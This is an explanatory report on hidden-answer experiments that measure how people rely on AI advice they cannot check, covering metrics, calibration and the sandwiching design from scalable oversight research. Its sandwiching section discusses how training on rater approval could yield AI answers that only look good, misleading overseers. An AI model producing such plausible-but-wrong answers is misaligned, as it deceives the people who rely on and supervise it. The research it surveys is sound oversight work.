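# Experiments with hidden answers: how people rely on AI for questions they cannot judge

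## Why researchers study trust with answers only they know

Researchers use hidden-answer experiments to study when people trust AI advice on questions they cannot settle themselves, and whether that trust is justified. The researchers have the correct answers but withhold them. The participants lack the knowledge, text, time or tools to find those answers, so they have to decide whether to believe an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model. The questions come from law, medicine, physics, films, short stories and computer programming.

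Medicine shows why researchers study how people rely on answers they cannot judge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios of an illness to treat as their own, and asked what care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Most could consult a chatbot. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Someone without medical training has little basis for telling which reply is right, since both are fluent and sound like things a doctor might say about a headache. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

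If this had happened at home, the outcome would not have shown whether the advice was good either. If the headache passes in the dark room, the advice looks good, although it was dangerous for those symptoms. If the other person goes to hospital and the scan is clear, the chatbot looks alarmist, although it was right to send them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that this is usually the case. The results of advice about money, diet or a career take a long time to appear. A failed job application has many causes besides the AI's suggestions, and some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

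Experience is an especially poor guide to which medical treatments work, because many illnesses go away by themselves. Hartman (2009), in *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*, explains that patients and practitioners then credit whatever treatment came before. Believers in echinacea, a herbal remedy, keep taking it for colds despite the evidence against it, and according to *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, belief in alternative medicine seems to be strongest for conditions that often clear up without treatment. Bad chatbot advice about a cold would presumably get the same undeserved credit.

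Many people do not get a second opinion on what a chatbot tells them. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health-policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 42% of those who asked about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. Of the people who asked about physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and 69% trusted AI tools to be reliable on the subject. That satisfaction and trust may be deserved, but we can't tell from the poll because KFF did not compare the answers with correct ones.

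### The basic design

Researchers get round this by deciding the correct answers first. Bean and colleagues had three doctors revise each scenario until all three agreed on the right level of care. Four more doctors, who did not know what the first group had intended, then listed the conditions they would consider. Because this is done before any participant sees a question, what counts as correct does not depend on what participants or the AI say.

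In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people recruited online each faced four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and estimated the probability that they were right. Without that record, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant who ended up agreeing with the AI had agreed with it from the start.

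Next they questioned a chatbot, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, for as long as they liked. They knew that it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had picked the four questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was correct on exactly three. They included one it got wrong because, if the AI were always right, blind acceptance would look like good judgement.

After the conversation, participants answered again with a new probability. Because the question was the same, the difference between the two answers is a fair measure of the conversation's effect. Psychologists call this sequence of judgement, advice and second judgement the judge-advisor system, and it long predates chatbots. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a short version in which participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read an AI's prediction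 and explanation, and predicted again.

Recchia and colleagues used the answer key only after participants had finished. They found that participants had been right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot, while the chatbot's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Scoring comes last because a participant who learns that the chatbot was wrong on question two will treat it differently on question three, and the researchers would no longer be studying someone who has to judge its answers without knowing the correct ones.

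### Reliance, trust, confidence and feedback

People use the word "trust" for several things that researchers distinguish in these experiments. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the AI's answer or letting it change one's own. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two ways it can go wrong. Over-reliance is accepting an answer that is wrong according to the answer key, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right.

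Trust is an attitude, and researchers measure it by asking people. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) follows an established definition of trust as a judgement, made under uncertainty, that an adviser will help one reach one's goals. The paper focuses on people who lack the knowledge to verify the advice, a position it calls epistemic dependence. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded an AI's replies to patients' questions, and members of the public then rated those replies. The public found the replies that the physicians had graded as low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as replies written by doctors, and said they would probably follow them. This is strong evidence about attitudes but weaker evidence about reliance, since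 nobody in the study had to act on anything.

People can rate an AI as less accurate and still follow its answers about as often. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students discussed five questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students whose assistant had argued for wrong answers rated it as wrong more often, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but 89% of them adopted its answer to the fifth question, against 90% of the other group.

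In this report, confidence means how likely a participant thinks their own answer is to be right. It can rise while accuracy falls. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and offered some of them an AI that was nearly always wrong. When no money was at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. The next section gives the formulas for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

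Feedback means telling participants during the experiment whether an answer was right. The always-wrong assistant in Jones and colleagues' study persuaded 89% of students who got no feedback. In an otherwise identical experiment where students saw the correct answer after each conversation, it persuaded 61%. A study that gives feedback therefore measures how quickly people learn. That is reasonable to study, but the results will tend to make people who use AI without feedback look better at judging its answers than they are. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants got feedback after every question, and the paper includes the caveat that in practice users may never find out whether the model was correct.

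The competence gap is whatever the participant lacks that would settle the question. It depends on the participant, not the question. One film question was about the vehicle that a character called Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Hardly anyone remembers, but anyone can find out by watching the film. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants did not know what care a haemorrhage requires, but doctors did. In all such cases the participant cannot know the answer but somebody else can, and researchers get the answer key from that person.

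Researchers cannot score answers to a question when nobody knows the correct one. Passi and colleagues observe that most if not all research on reliance assumes a known correct answer, which is not always available with generative AI. This limitation matters because some of the interest in these experiments comes from people worried about AI that outperforms every expert. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) build on a proposal known as sandwiching and state explicitly that their non-expert participants stand in for all of us in that future. The participants have no straightforward way to be certain of any decision, but experts can catch their mistakes afterwards. The findings of such a study apply only by analogy to questions that nobody can answer.

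### Four ways to create the gap

Missing expertise is the most natural kind of gap, as in the medical and legal examples above. It puts participants in a position like that of a real patient or client. But expertise comes in degrees, and participants already know a little that the researchers cannot see and may learn more from a search engine. The answer key is also only as good as the experts who wrote it.

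Researchers can also ask about a passage or some background facts and have participants judge the AI's answer without seeing them. The answer key is unusually reliable because any careful reader of the text can confirm it, and researchers can remove the participants' disadvantage by giving them the text. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people without the background agreed with 61% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 47% for people who had it. The setup is artificial, though, because a passage can be quoted to participants a few lines at a time, while most of what a doctor knows cannot.

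A short enough time limit makes almost anyone a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. This method requires no specialists, and the same people could check the answers themselves given an afternoon. But people under time pressure may rely on an AI for reasons that would disappear if they had more time, so they may behave differently from people who lack the knowledge to judge its answers.

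The last gap is the lack of any way to test an answer, and it arises mostly in programming. Code can look right and fail on an input that its author never tried. Researchers therefore score it with a hidden test suite, a set of automated checks that the author or reviewer never sees. This automated scoring avoids much argument, although a suite catches only the failures its writers thought of. Skilled programmers with a computer can write their own tests, but people may not bother. Passi and colleagues cite a study in which college students accepted several incorrect suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot without reviewing them properly.

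### Two checks that every study needs

Researchers have to measure the competence gap between participants and the AI to know that it exists. They usually do this with an unassisted baseline, the participants' score on the same kind of question without the AI. This score should be near chance, which is 50% for two options and 20% for five, or at least well below the AI's score. Otherwise the participants could have managed alone, and their agreement with the AI shows very little. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants scored 55% unassisted and the chatbot scored 75%, which comfortably meets this standard.

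Bowman and colleagues ran into this problem. Each of their two tasks had five participants, one of whom did far better alone than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on specialised exam questions and 89% against 49% on the timed stories. Both high scorers also beat the AI's best result. The researchers excluded them because the experiment only makes sense for people who lack something the AI can supply. The reasoning is sound, but with groups this small, the baseline depends heavily on a decision made after the scores were in.

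An average score near chance can also mislead. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues scored 49% on 30 two-option puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general fact, which looks like guessing. But in an earlier trial of the same puzzles, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% on one puzzle to 88% on another. When four in five people choose the wrong one of two options, they share a misconception rather than guess. Being sure of a wrong answer is different from having no idea, and Jones and colleagues found that the less confident students were at first, the more readily they sided with the AI. A baseline is therefore more useful when it reports accuracy and confidence for each question.

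The results also depend on what people without the AI can use instead. Marcoccia and colleagues used a separate group with no AI as their baseline. Bean and colleagues let their comparison group use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. That group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as the people with chatbots. The chatbots dated from 2024, so the exact figure is probably out of date, but this test is more demanding than the basic design because it compares AI with ordinary resources rather than with no help.

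Researchers also have to guard against leaks, because participants who get hold of the answers can judge the AI for themselves without the researchers noticing. Jones and colleagues told their students not to look anything up, asked at the end whether they had, and promised that an honest answer would not affect their compensation. They excluded the students who admitted it: one in the first experiment, three in the second and at least 17 in the third, which had 486 students. This method misses anyone who doesn't admit to looking things up. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which participants had overcome a wrong answer from the chatbot, and found one person who had broken the rules by asking an outside source and one who already knew the answer.

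Answers can also leak into an AI's training data. If a language model saw a published exam question in training, its score on that question is a poor guide to how it will do with a new patient, so Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted an AI that would fail, so they chose film details minor enough to be largely absent from text online. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost everything wrong. But GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on Monica's vehicle, were often right about the rest, so a participant who consulted one of them could have got most of the answers.

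## Measuring reliance and calibration against a hidden answer key

On a question with two options, a decision scored against the answer key has four possible outcomes, because the AI is right or wrong and the participant accepts or rejects its answer. Participants are correct if they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed people used-car listings and asked whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the answer key. The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Sixty participants saw the AI's verdict with no explanation, and their decisions fell out like this:

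| Share of all decisions | Participant accepts | Participant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (75%) | 50.8% | 24.2% (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong (25%) | 14.1% (over-reliance) | 10.9% |

These participants were correct about 62% of the time. The table shows more under-reliance than over-reliance because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which gave participants three times as many chances to under-rely. Dividing by the number of chances corrects for this. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that participants accepted, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right AI answers that they rejected. In the car study, the over-reliance rate was 56% and the under-reliance rate was 32%.

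Papers don't all use these denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered questions with AI help, reports 1.7% over-reliance and 3.9% under-reliance, and concludes that under-reliance is the larger problem. But the 1.7% is a share of all the times a team was right at first, including those when the AI agreed with the team and so couldn't mislead it. If the AI was usually right on those questions, the figure could be tiny even if teams often gave in to wrong advice.

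### Comparing answers before and after advice

Counting acceptances has another weakness. If a participant already thinks the price is too high and the AI agrees, the participant has "accepted" the advice without relying on it at all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for an answer before the advice as well as after it, and analyse only the questions on which the participant and the AI disagreed at first. They define two measures:

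- Relative AI reliance: of the questions where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share on which the participant switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the questions where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share on which the participant kept the original answer.

Someone who always took good advice and always resisted bad advice would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and those who got only the AI's verdict scored 30% on AI reliance and 72% on self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it is weak evidence for that. These people switched their answer 28% of the time when the advice was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right. They were reluctant to change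 their minds in both cases, and anyone who rarely changes their mind will score well on self-reliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide the rate at which people adopt helpful advice by the rate at which they adopt harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether or not it is right. For the hotel reviews, the ratio was about 1.05, rising to about 1.27 for participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict.

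When questions have more than two options, measures of over-reliance can differ even if they share a name. Bo and colleagues used five-option questions from the American law-school admission test, and participants were right only 36% of the time at first. The researchers counted participants as over-relying if they switched from one wrong answer to another wrong answer suggested by the AI. Schemmer and colleagues' formula leaves that case out because the participant was not right at first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed standard. Ten studies used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten judged only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, and two classified reliance by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

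Asking for an answer first may also change how people behave. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no independent first attempt, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Bo and colleagues worry instead that paid online participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to think about the question, which could make over-reliance artificially high. Both concerns seem reasonable to me. A before-and-after experiment probably understates how much people rely on a chatbot when they consult it before thinking for themselves.

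Researchers can estimate switching even without recording people's first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by comparing people who saw AI advice with a separate group who didn't. Suppose 40% of the group without advice disagree with the AI's answer to a question, compared with 30% of the group who saw it. Disagreement is lower by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25%. This is a group average, so it can't identify who changed their mind.

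### When checking beats accepting everything

The participants in the car study were right 62% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every AI verdict. That 75% is the deference baseline, and people improve on the AI's accuracy only if they beat it. Whether they can depends on how often the AI is right and how good they are at checking its verdicts.

Let p be the share of questions the AI gets right, r the share of its wrong answers that the participant rejects, and u the share of its right answers that the participant rejects. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one. The participant's accuracy is therefore

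p(1 − u) + (1 − p)r.

Accepting everything scores p. Subtracting p from the participant's accuracy leaves (1 − p)r − pu, the errors caught minus the right answers thrown away. This is positive only if

r/u > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which are 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. So a participant checking the 95% AI has to be 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to match the accuracy of accepting every answer.

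Take someone who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 6:

| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | Score with checking | Score by accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 3 | 82.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 87% | 90% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% | 95% |

This person's skill is the same in every row, but only five of every 100 answers from the 95% AI are wrong. The participant catches three of those and rejects 9.5 of the 95 right answers. For this person, checking stops helping once the AI is right about 86% of the time. Even someone who caught every error from the 95% AI would do worse than someone who accepted every answer if they rejected more than about 5% of the right ones.

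Somebody who can't tell right answers from wrong ones rejects both at the same rate. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such a person cannot be expected to score higher than an AI that is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person accepts 70% of its answers at random, the expected score is 58%. They also show that a person who rejects too many answers cannot beat the AI, however good their judgement is. To beat an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person has to accept more than 80% of its answers.

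In the car study, participants who saw only the verdict rejected 44% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.4 when they needed 3. Other participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. They scored 67%, compared with 62% for the verdict-only group, because they rejected fewer right answers. They also rejected fewer wrong answers, 35%. Participants who accept more of what a mostly correct AI says will usually become more accurate, even if they get worse at noticing its mistakes.

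The suspicion that helps people catch an AI's mistakes tends to fall on its correct answers too. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the AI was misleading on five questions and correct on 19. Participants who did better on the five tended to do worse on the 19 (correlation −0.42). So a person cannot set r and u independently, and advice to "be more sceptical of AI" may raise both.

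The break-even rule assumes that there are only two options and that all mistakes are equally bad. With more than two options, a participant who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. If there are five options and the participant guesses among the remaining four, only a quarter of those rejections lead to the right answer, so the ratio needed against a 75% AI rises from 3 to 12. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, checking is worthwhile when k × r/u exceeds p/(1 − p). With the 95% AI, the participant in the table should keep checking if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Medical advice can easily meet that condition, since a missed haemorrhage is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

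The rule also assumes that the AI has one fixed answer to accept or reject, which is not always true of a chatbot. In 72 conversations, Recchia and colleagues' participants answered correctly although the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation. Under the rule, those participants rejected the AI's answer, even though they agreed with what they had read.

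### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Many experiments also ask participants how likely they are to be right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare each bin's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap is the calibration error. Bowman and colleagues used five bins, centred on 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%. If 39% of the answers given 42% confidence are right, the gap for that bin is three points.

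Bowman and colleagues gave each bin equal weight. A common alternative weights each bin's gap by its number of answers, and the difference can be large. Suppose a participant gives 90 answers at 80% confidence, of which 72 are right, and ten at 100% confidence, of which six are right. The gaps are 0 and 40 points, so the calibration error is 20 points with equal weights and 4 points when weighted by number of answers. A low calibration error doesn't imply high accuracy. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, AI help raised accuracy from 57% to 75% while calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points.

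The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of how many answers are right.

Consider three participants who each get 75 out of 100 questions right but express their confidence differently:

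| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% every time | 0 points | 0.1875 |
| 95% every time | 20 points | 0.2275 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 60% on 50 answers (30 right) | 0 points | 0.165 |

For the participant who always says 75%, each right answer adds 0.25², or 0.0625, and each wrong answer adds 0.75², or 0.5625. With three right answers for every wrong one, the average is 0.1875. Always saying 95% would add only 0.0025 for each right answer but 0.9025 for each wrong one, raising the average to 0.2275.

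The participant who says 75% every time is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. That requires discrimination, which means being more confident about right answers than wrong ones. The participant who says 90% on some answers and 60% on others has it. Someone with time to recheck only half of that participant's answers should choose the 60% group, which contains 20 of the 25 mistakes.

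The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the table, 0.1875 is the score for being right 75% of the time with no calibration error and no discrimination. Overconfidence by 20 points adds 0.2², or 0.04. Separating the answers into groups that are 90% and 60% right, each 15 points from the average, subtracts 0.15², or 0.0225. Because the two effects can offset each other, a Brier score alone doesn't show whether a participant is overconfident or unable to spot mistakes.

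A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for anyone who always states the same confidence, and 70% for the participant who says 90% or 60%. A person also needs discrimination to beat the deference baseline, because someone who thinks each of an AI's answers is 75% likely to be right would sensibly accept them all.

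Brier scores come in two conventions, and mixing them up can lead to the wrong conclusion. The definition above squares one error per question. Some researchers square the error for each option and add the squares, which doubles the score on two-option questions, so always saying 50% scores 0.5 rather than 0.25. Recchia and colleagues report 0.329 for participants who just talked to the chatbot and 0.376 for participants who first read its arguments for both answers. Under the definition above, both groups would have done worse than people who always said 50%. That is hard to believe, because the participants who just talked to the chatbot were right 69% of the time and would have scored only 0.31 even if they had claimed complete certainty every time. The figures are much more plausible on the doubled scale, which would make them about 0.165 and 0.188 under the definition above.

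### How often the AI should be wrong

Researchers choose how often participants see a wrong answer, and that choice affects most of the numbers above. The hotel-review program was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Bo and colleagues also gave right and wrong advice equally often. Other researchers keep the AI's error rate close to its natural level.

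Making the AI wrong half the time is the efficient way to test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. If participants give 400 answers and the AI is right 95% of the time, only 20 answers test whether people reject bad advice, and an estimated rejection rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the AI is wrong half the time, 200 answers test this, and the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

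But such an experiment can't show whether people improve on the AI they would really use. The participant with a ratio of 6 beats the deference baseline by 25 points if the AI is right half the time, but falls 6.5 points short if it is right 95% of the time. For this reason, Bo and colleagues warn against treating the joint scores in their study as realistic. Calibration measurements have the same problem. Someone who reports 75% confidence because chatbots are usually right may be well calibrated in everyday use, but will look 25 points overconfident in an experiment where the chatbot is wrong half the time.

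One fix is to measure r and u with many wrong answers, then put them into the formula with the AI's natural accuracy. This works only if people would reject answers at the same rates when errors are rarer, and they may not if they notice the errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool for making diagrams after it had made one error, and $0.21 after five. But a failed diagram is presumably easier to recognise than a wrong answer about contract law. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who got no feedback kept following an assistant that was always wrong, so the rates may be fairly stable when errors are hard to see.

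The source of the errors also matters. Bo and colleagues had a model write advice for both a right and a wrong answer to the same law-school question, so participants saw arguments for answers the model might never have chosen. An AI's own mistakes are concentrated on questions that are hard for it, which may also be hard for people. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-5.1's own mistakes and controlled only how many of them participants saw. That is closer to real use, but the listings with wrong advice could be harder to judge than the others.

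Recchia and colleagues chose a rate of one wrong answer in four. This keeps the deference baseline, the score a participant would get by always accepting the AI's answer, high at 75%, while leaving enough errors to study. But each participant saw only one wrong answer, so the researchers could estimate how often the group rejected wrong answers but not how good any one person was at it.

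## Sandwiching an AI between non-experts and experts

Scores for reliance and calibration can show that people judge an AI's answers badly, but not what would help them judge better. Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing what would help. Researchers choose an AI that knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the AI using any method they can devise, and the experts mark the result at the end.

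Sandwiching comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to rate answers and adjusting the model towards the answers they prefer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that raters will sometimes lack the knowledge to rate correctly. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for instance, may take expertise in both medicine and law. An AI trained on such ratings could come to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways the raters can't see. This could happen without anyone designing it to deceive, because training rewards answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are true.

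Irving and Askell wanted experiments on the raters, and thought researchers should not have to wait for better AI to run them. People could play the role of the AI, and the participants judging them would know this. Recchia and colleagues credit Irving and Askell's paper with anticipating sandwiching.

Two years later, the stand-ins were no longer necessary. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, started from GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had. "Narrowly superhuman" means better than a particular group of people at one kind of task,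 not better than everyone.

Cotra suggested having experts train a model first, then looking for a way for non-experts to train one equally well. For example, software engineers might teach a model to write short programs, and people who can't code would then try to match the result. Bilingual speakers might train a translation model, and people who speak only one language would try to do the same with a dictionary. The non-experts could have help, such as other models that explain technical terms or a procedure that splits a hard judgement among many people.

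A company that wanted a good coding assistant would never build it without engineers, because it could pay them to help. Cotra accepts that this restriction makes the work much harder than a commercial project would need to be. The restriction is meant as practice for supervising AI that knows more than any available expert.

### The three roles and the two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol. The experts can do the task or judge it reliably, and they serve only as a reference for scoring. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it or to check the AI's work. The model, which falls between the two groups, has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably apply it.

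That last condition separates capability from alignment. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it a few worked examples, gets it to perform well. They call a capable model misaligned on a task if it does badly when someone simply asks it to do the task. Without this distinction, an experiment could not show whether a model gave a wrong answer because it lacked the ability or because a simple request did not elicit the right one.

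In the inner loop, the non-experts try a method, look at what the model produces, and change the method until they are convinced that the model is doing the task well. They cannot ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written, so for medical advice they cannot consult clinicians or medical literature. They could, for example, ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable evidence. When the non-experts stop, the experts compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The experiment also tests whether the non-experts stop too early, because in real use no one would be there to correct them.

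In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method based on the experts' verdict and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that type works, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do.

The outer loop lets expert knowledge influence the choice of method. Researchers who try twenty methods and keep the highest-scoring one have used the answer key to choose it, and its score may be due to quirks of that task. Bowman and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal of finding a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without any expert verdict, on a wide range of tasks.

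### The objection that approval rewards appearances

Cotra published the proposal on an online forum for AI safety researchers, where one reader raised a serious objection to the broader programme. The reader argued that if human approval is the measure of success, training will produce an AI whose answers look good to people, whether or not they are good. Projects that train AI this way would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because the same appearances would mislead investors and engineers.

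The reader made an exception for sandwiching, in which experts who took no part in the training can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. But the reader also put an 80% probability on there being no way to solve the problem across subjects without major new ideas. The reader predicted that many people would overlook the requirement to keep the experts and all their data out of the training.

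Cotra endorsed that requirement, wished the original post had stressed it more, and agreed that answers which only look good are a major problem, but disagreed about what would follow. Cotra thought successful sandwiching would impress machine-learning researchers more than ordinary human feedback does, so they would not necessarily have an incentive to produce demonstrations that only appeared to work. She also thought that attempts at sandwiching might produce the missing ideas, and that too few people had tried for anyone to know how hard the problem was.

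The reader answered that people have been trying to solve this problem for centuries. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, so together they usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. This is a good reason not to expect an easy solution, but the example combines two difficulties. The owner can't check the lawyer's work, and also can't fully explain what the work is for. An exam question with a fixed answer involves only the first difficulty.

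Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used the sandwich design to study a task closer to the contract. A user begins with a vague request, such as wanting a recipe-sharing website. The AI then asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, and writes a requirements document. The score is the share of items in a hidden specification that the document satisfies. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, this method scored 0.55, compared with 0.36 for an open-ended conversation.

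The gain from the question-by-question method depends heavily on what it is compared with. Gemini scored 0.46 when it wrote the document from the request alone, so the open-ended conversation had lowered its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 with the question-by-question method and 0.60 with no conversation. In the main experiments, one language model played the user, answering from the hidden specification, and another marked the documents. Zhou and colleagues checked their simulated user against real users' responses, but the method may still work less well for real clients, who often can't say which option they need until they have seen the wrong one built.

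How much the original objection matters depends on the subject. Another participant in the forum discussion observed that a proposed room-temperature superconductor is far easier to test than to invent, so an answer that only sounded good would soon fail a test. Legal and medical advice is harder to test.

### What makes a project workable

A researcher on the same forum later proposed four requirements for choosing a task:

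- A trustworthy score, from experts or some other source of correct answers.
- An AI able to do better than the people supervising it. Researchers can check this by training the AI directly on the experts' scores, if they can afford to.
- Headroom, meaning that ordinary methods fall well short of what is possible, and fall short because the AI is aiming at the wrong thing and not because it lacks ability. Ideally a larger model would do no better.
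- A plausible and simple plan for improving on the ordinary methods.

The researcher applied these criteria to an imaginary project in which an AI answers questions about a long document and the people supervising it see only short snippets. The project got five out of five for the score, because anyone can check the answers by reading the whole document. It got four for the plan to train one model to find the most relevant quotation and another to choose the answer the quotation supports. It got three for the AI's advantage, which came from an artificial restriction on the people, and two for headroom, because a model trained on short documents might already do nearly as well as any cleverer method.

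The tasks with the clearest answer keys are not always the ones researchers can learn the most from, and some tasks have no usable key. If experts and non-experts disagree about a moral question, for example, it isn't obvious that the non-experts should try to reproduce the experts' opinion.

### The first experiment, in 2022

Nobody had tested the proposal when Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment. They wanted to show that suitable tasks existed, meaning tasks that careful people do poorly on alone but substantially better on when they can talk to the model. The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. It was a research system from 2022, so its scores are now of historical interest.

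One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used the timed short stories mentioned earlier, from a set called QuALITY. The researchers hired five participants for each task through the data-labelling company Surge AI and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

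Participants saw a chat window next to the question, its four options and a five-step confidence scale. The assistant did not receive the question automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask, though for QuALITY it had the whole story. A reset button cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it on the participant's screen. This was useful because the assistant rarely contradicted itself and, after a mistake, tended to make its later replies consistent with it.

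The table gives accuracy, with calibration error in brackets:

| | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% (6) | 49% (17) |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57% (6) | 59% (7) |
| Assistant, best method | 66% (16) | 67% (17) |
| Participant with assistant | 75% (12) | 77% (7) |
| Four participants' vote, alone | 66% (10) | 50% (15) |
| Four participants' vote, with assistant | 78% (18) | 86% (11) |
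| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

The best method without a participant had the assistant write out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the version to answer from. For the exam questions, the assistant also saw five solved examples. Participants with the assistant beat this method by about ten points on both tasks, and the assistant's direct answers by about 18. The ten-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions came up. With four people answering the same 100 questions, the standard error on a score of 75% is about 2 to 4 points, depending on how often they made the same mistakes.

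Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. The increase was mostly an improvement on the stories, because participants working alone had been right more often than they thought. Participants went from slightly underconfident to about five points overconfident on the exam questions.

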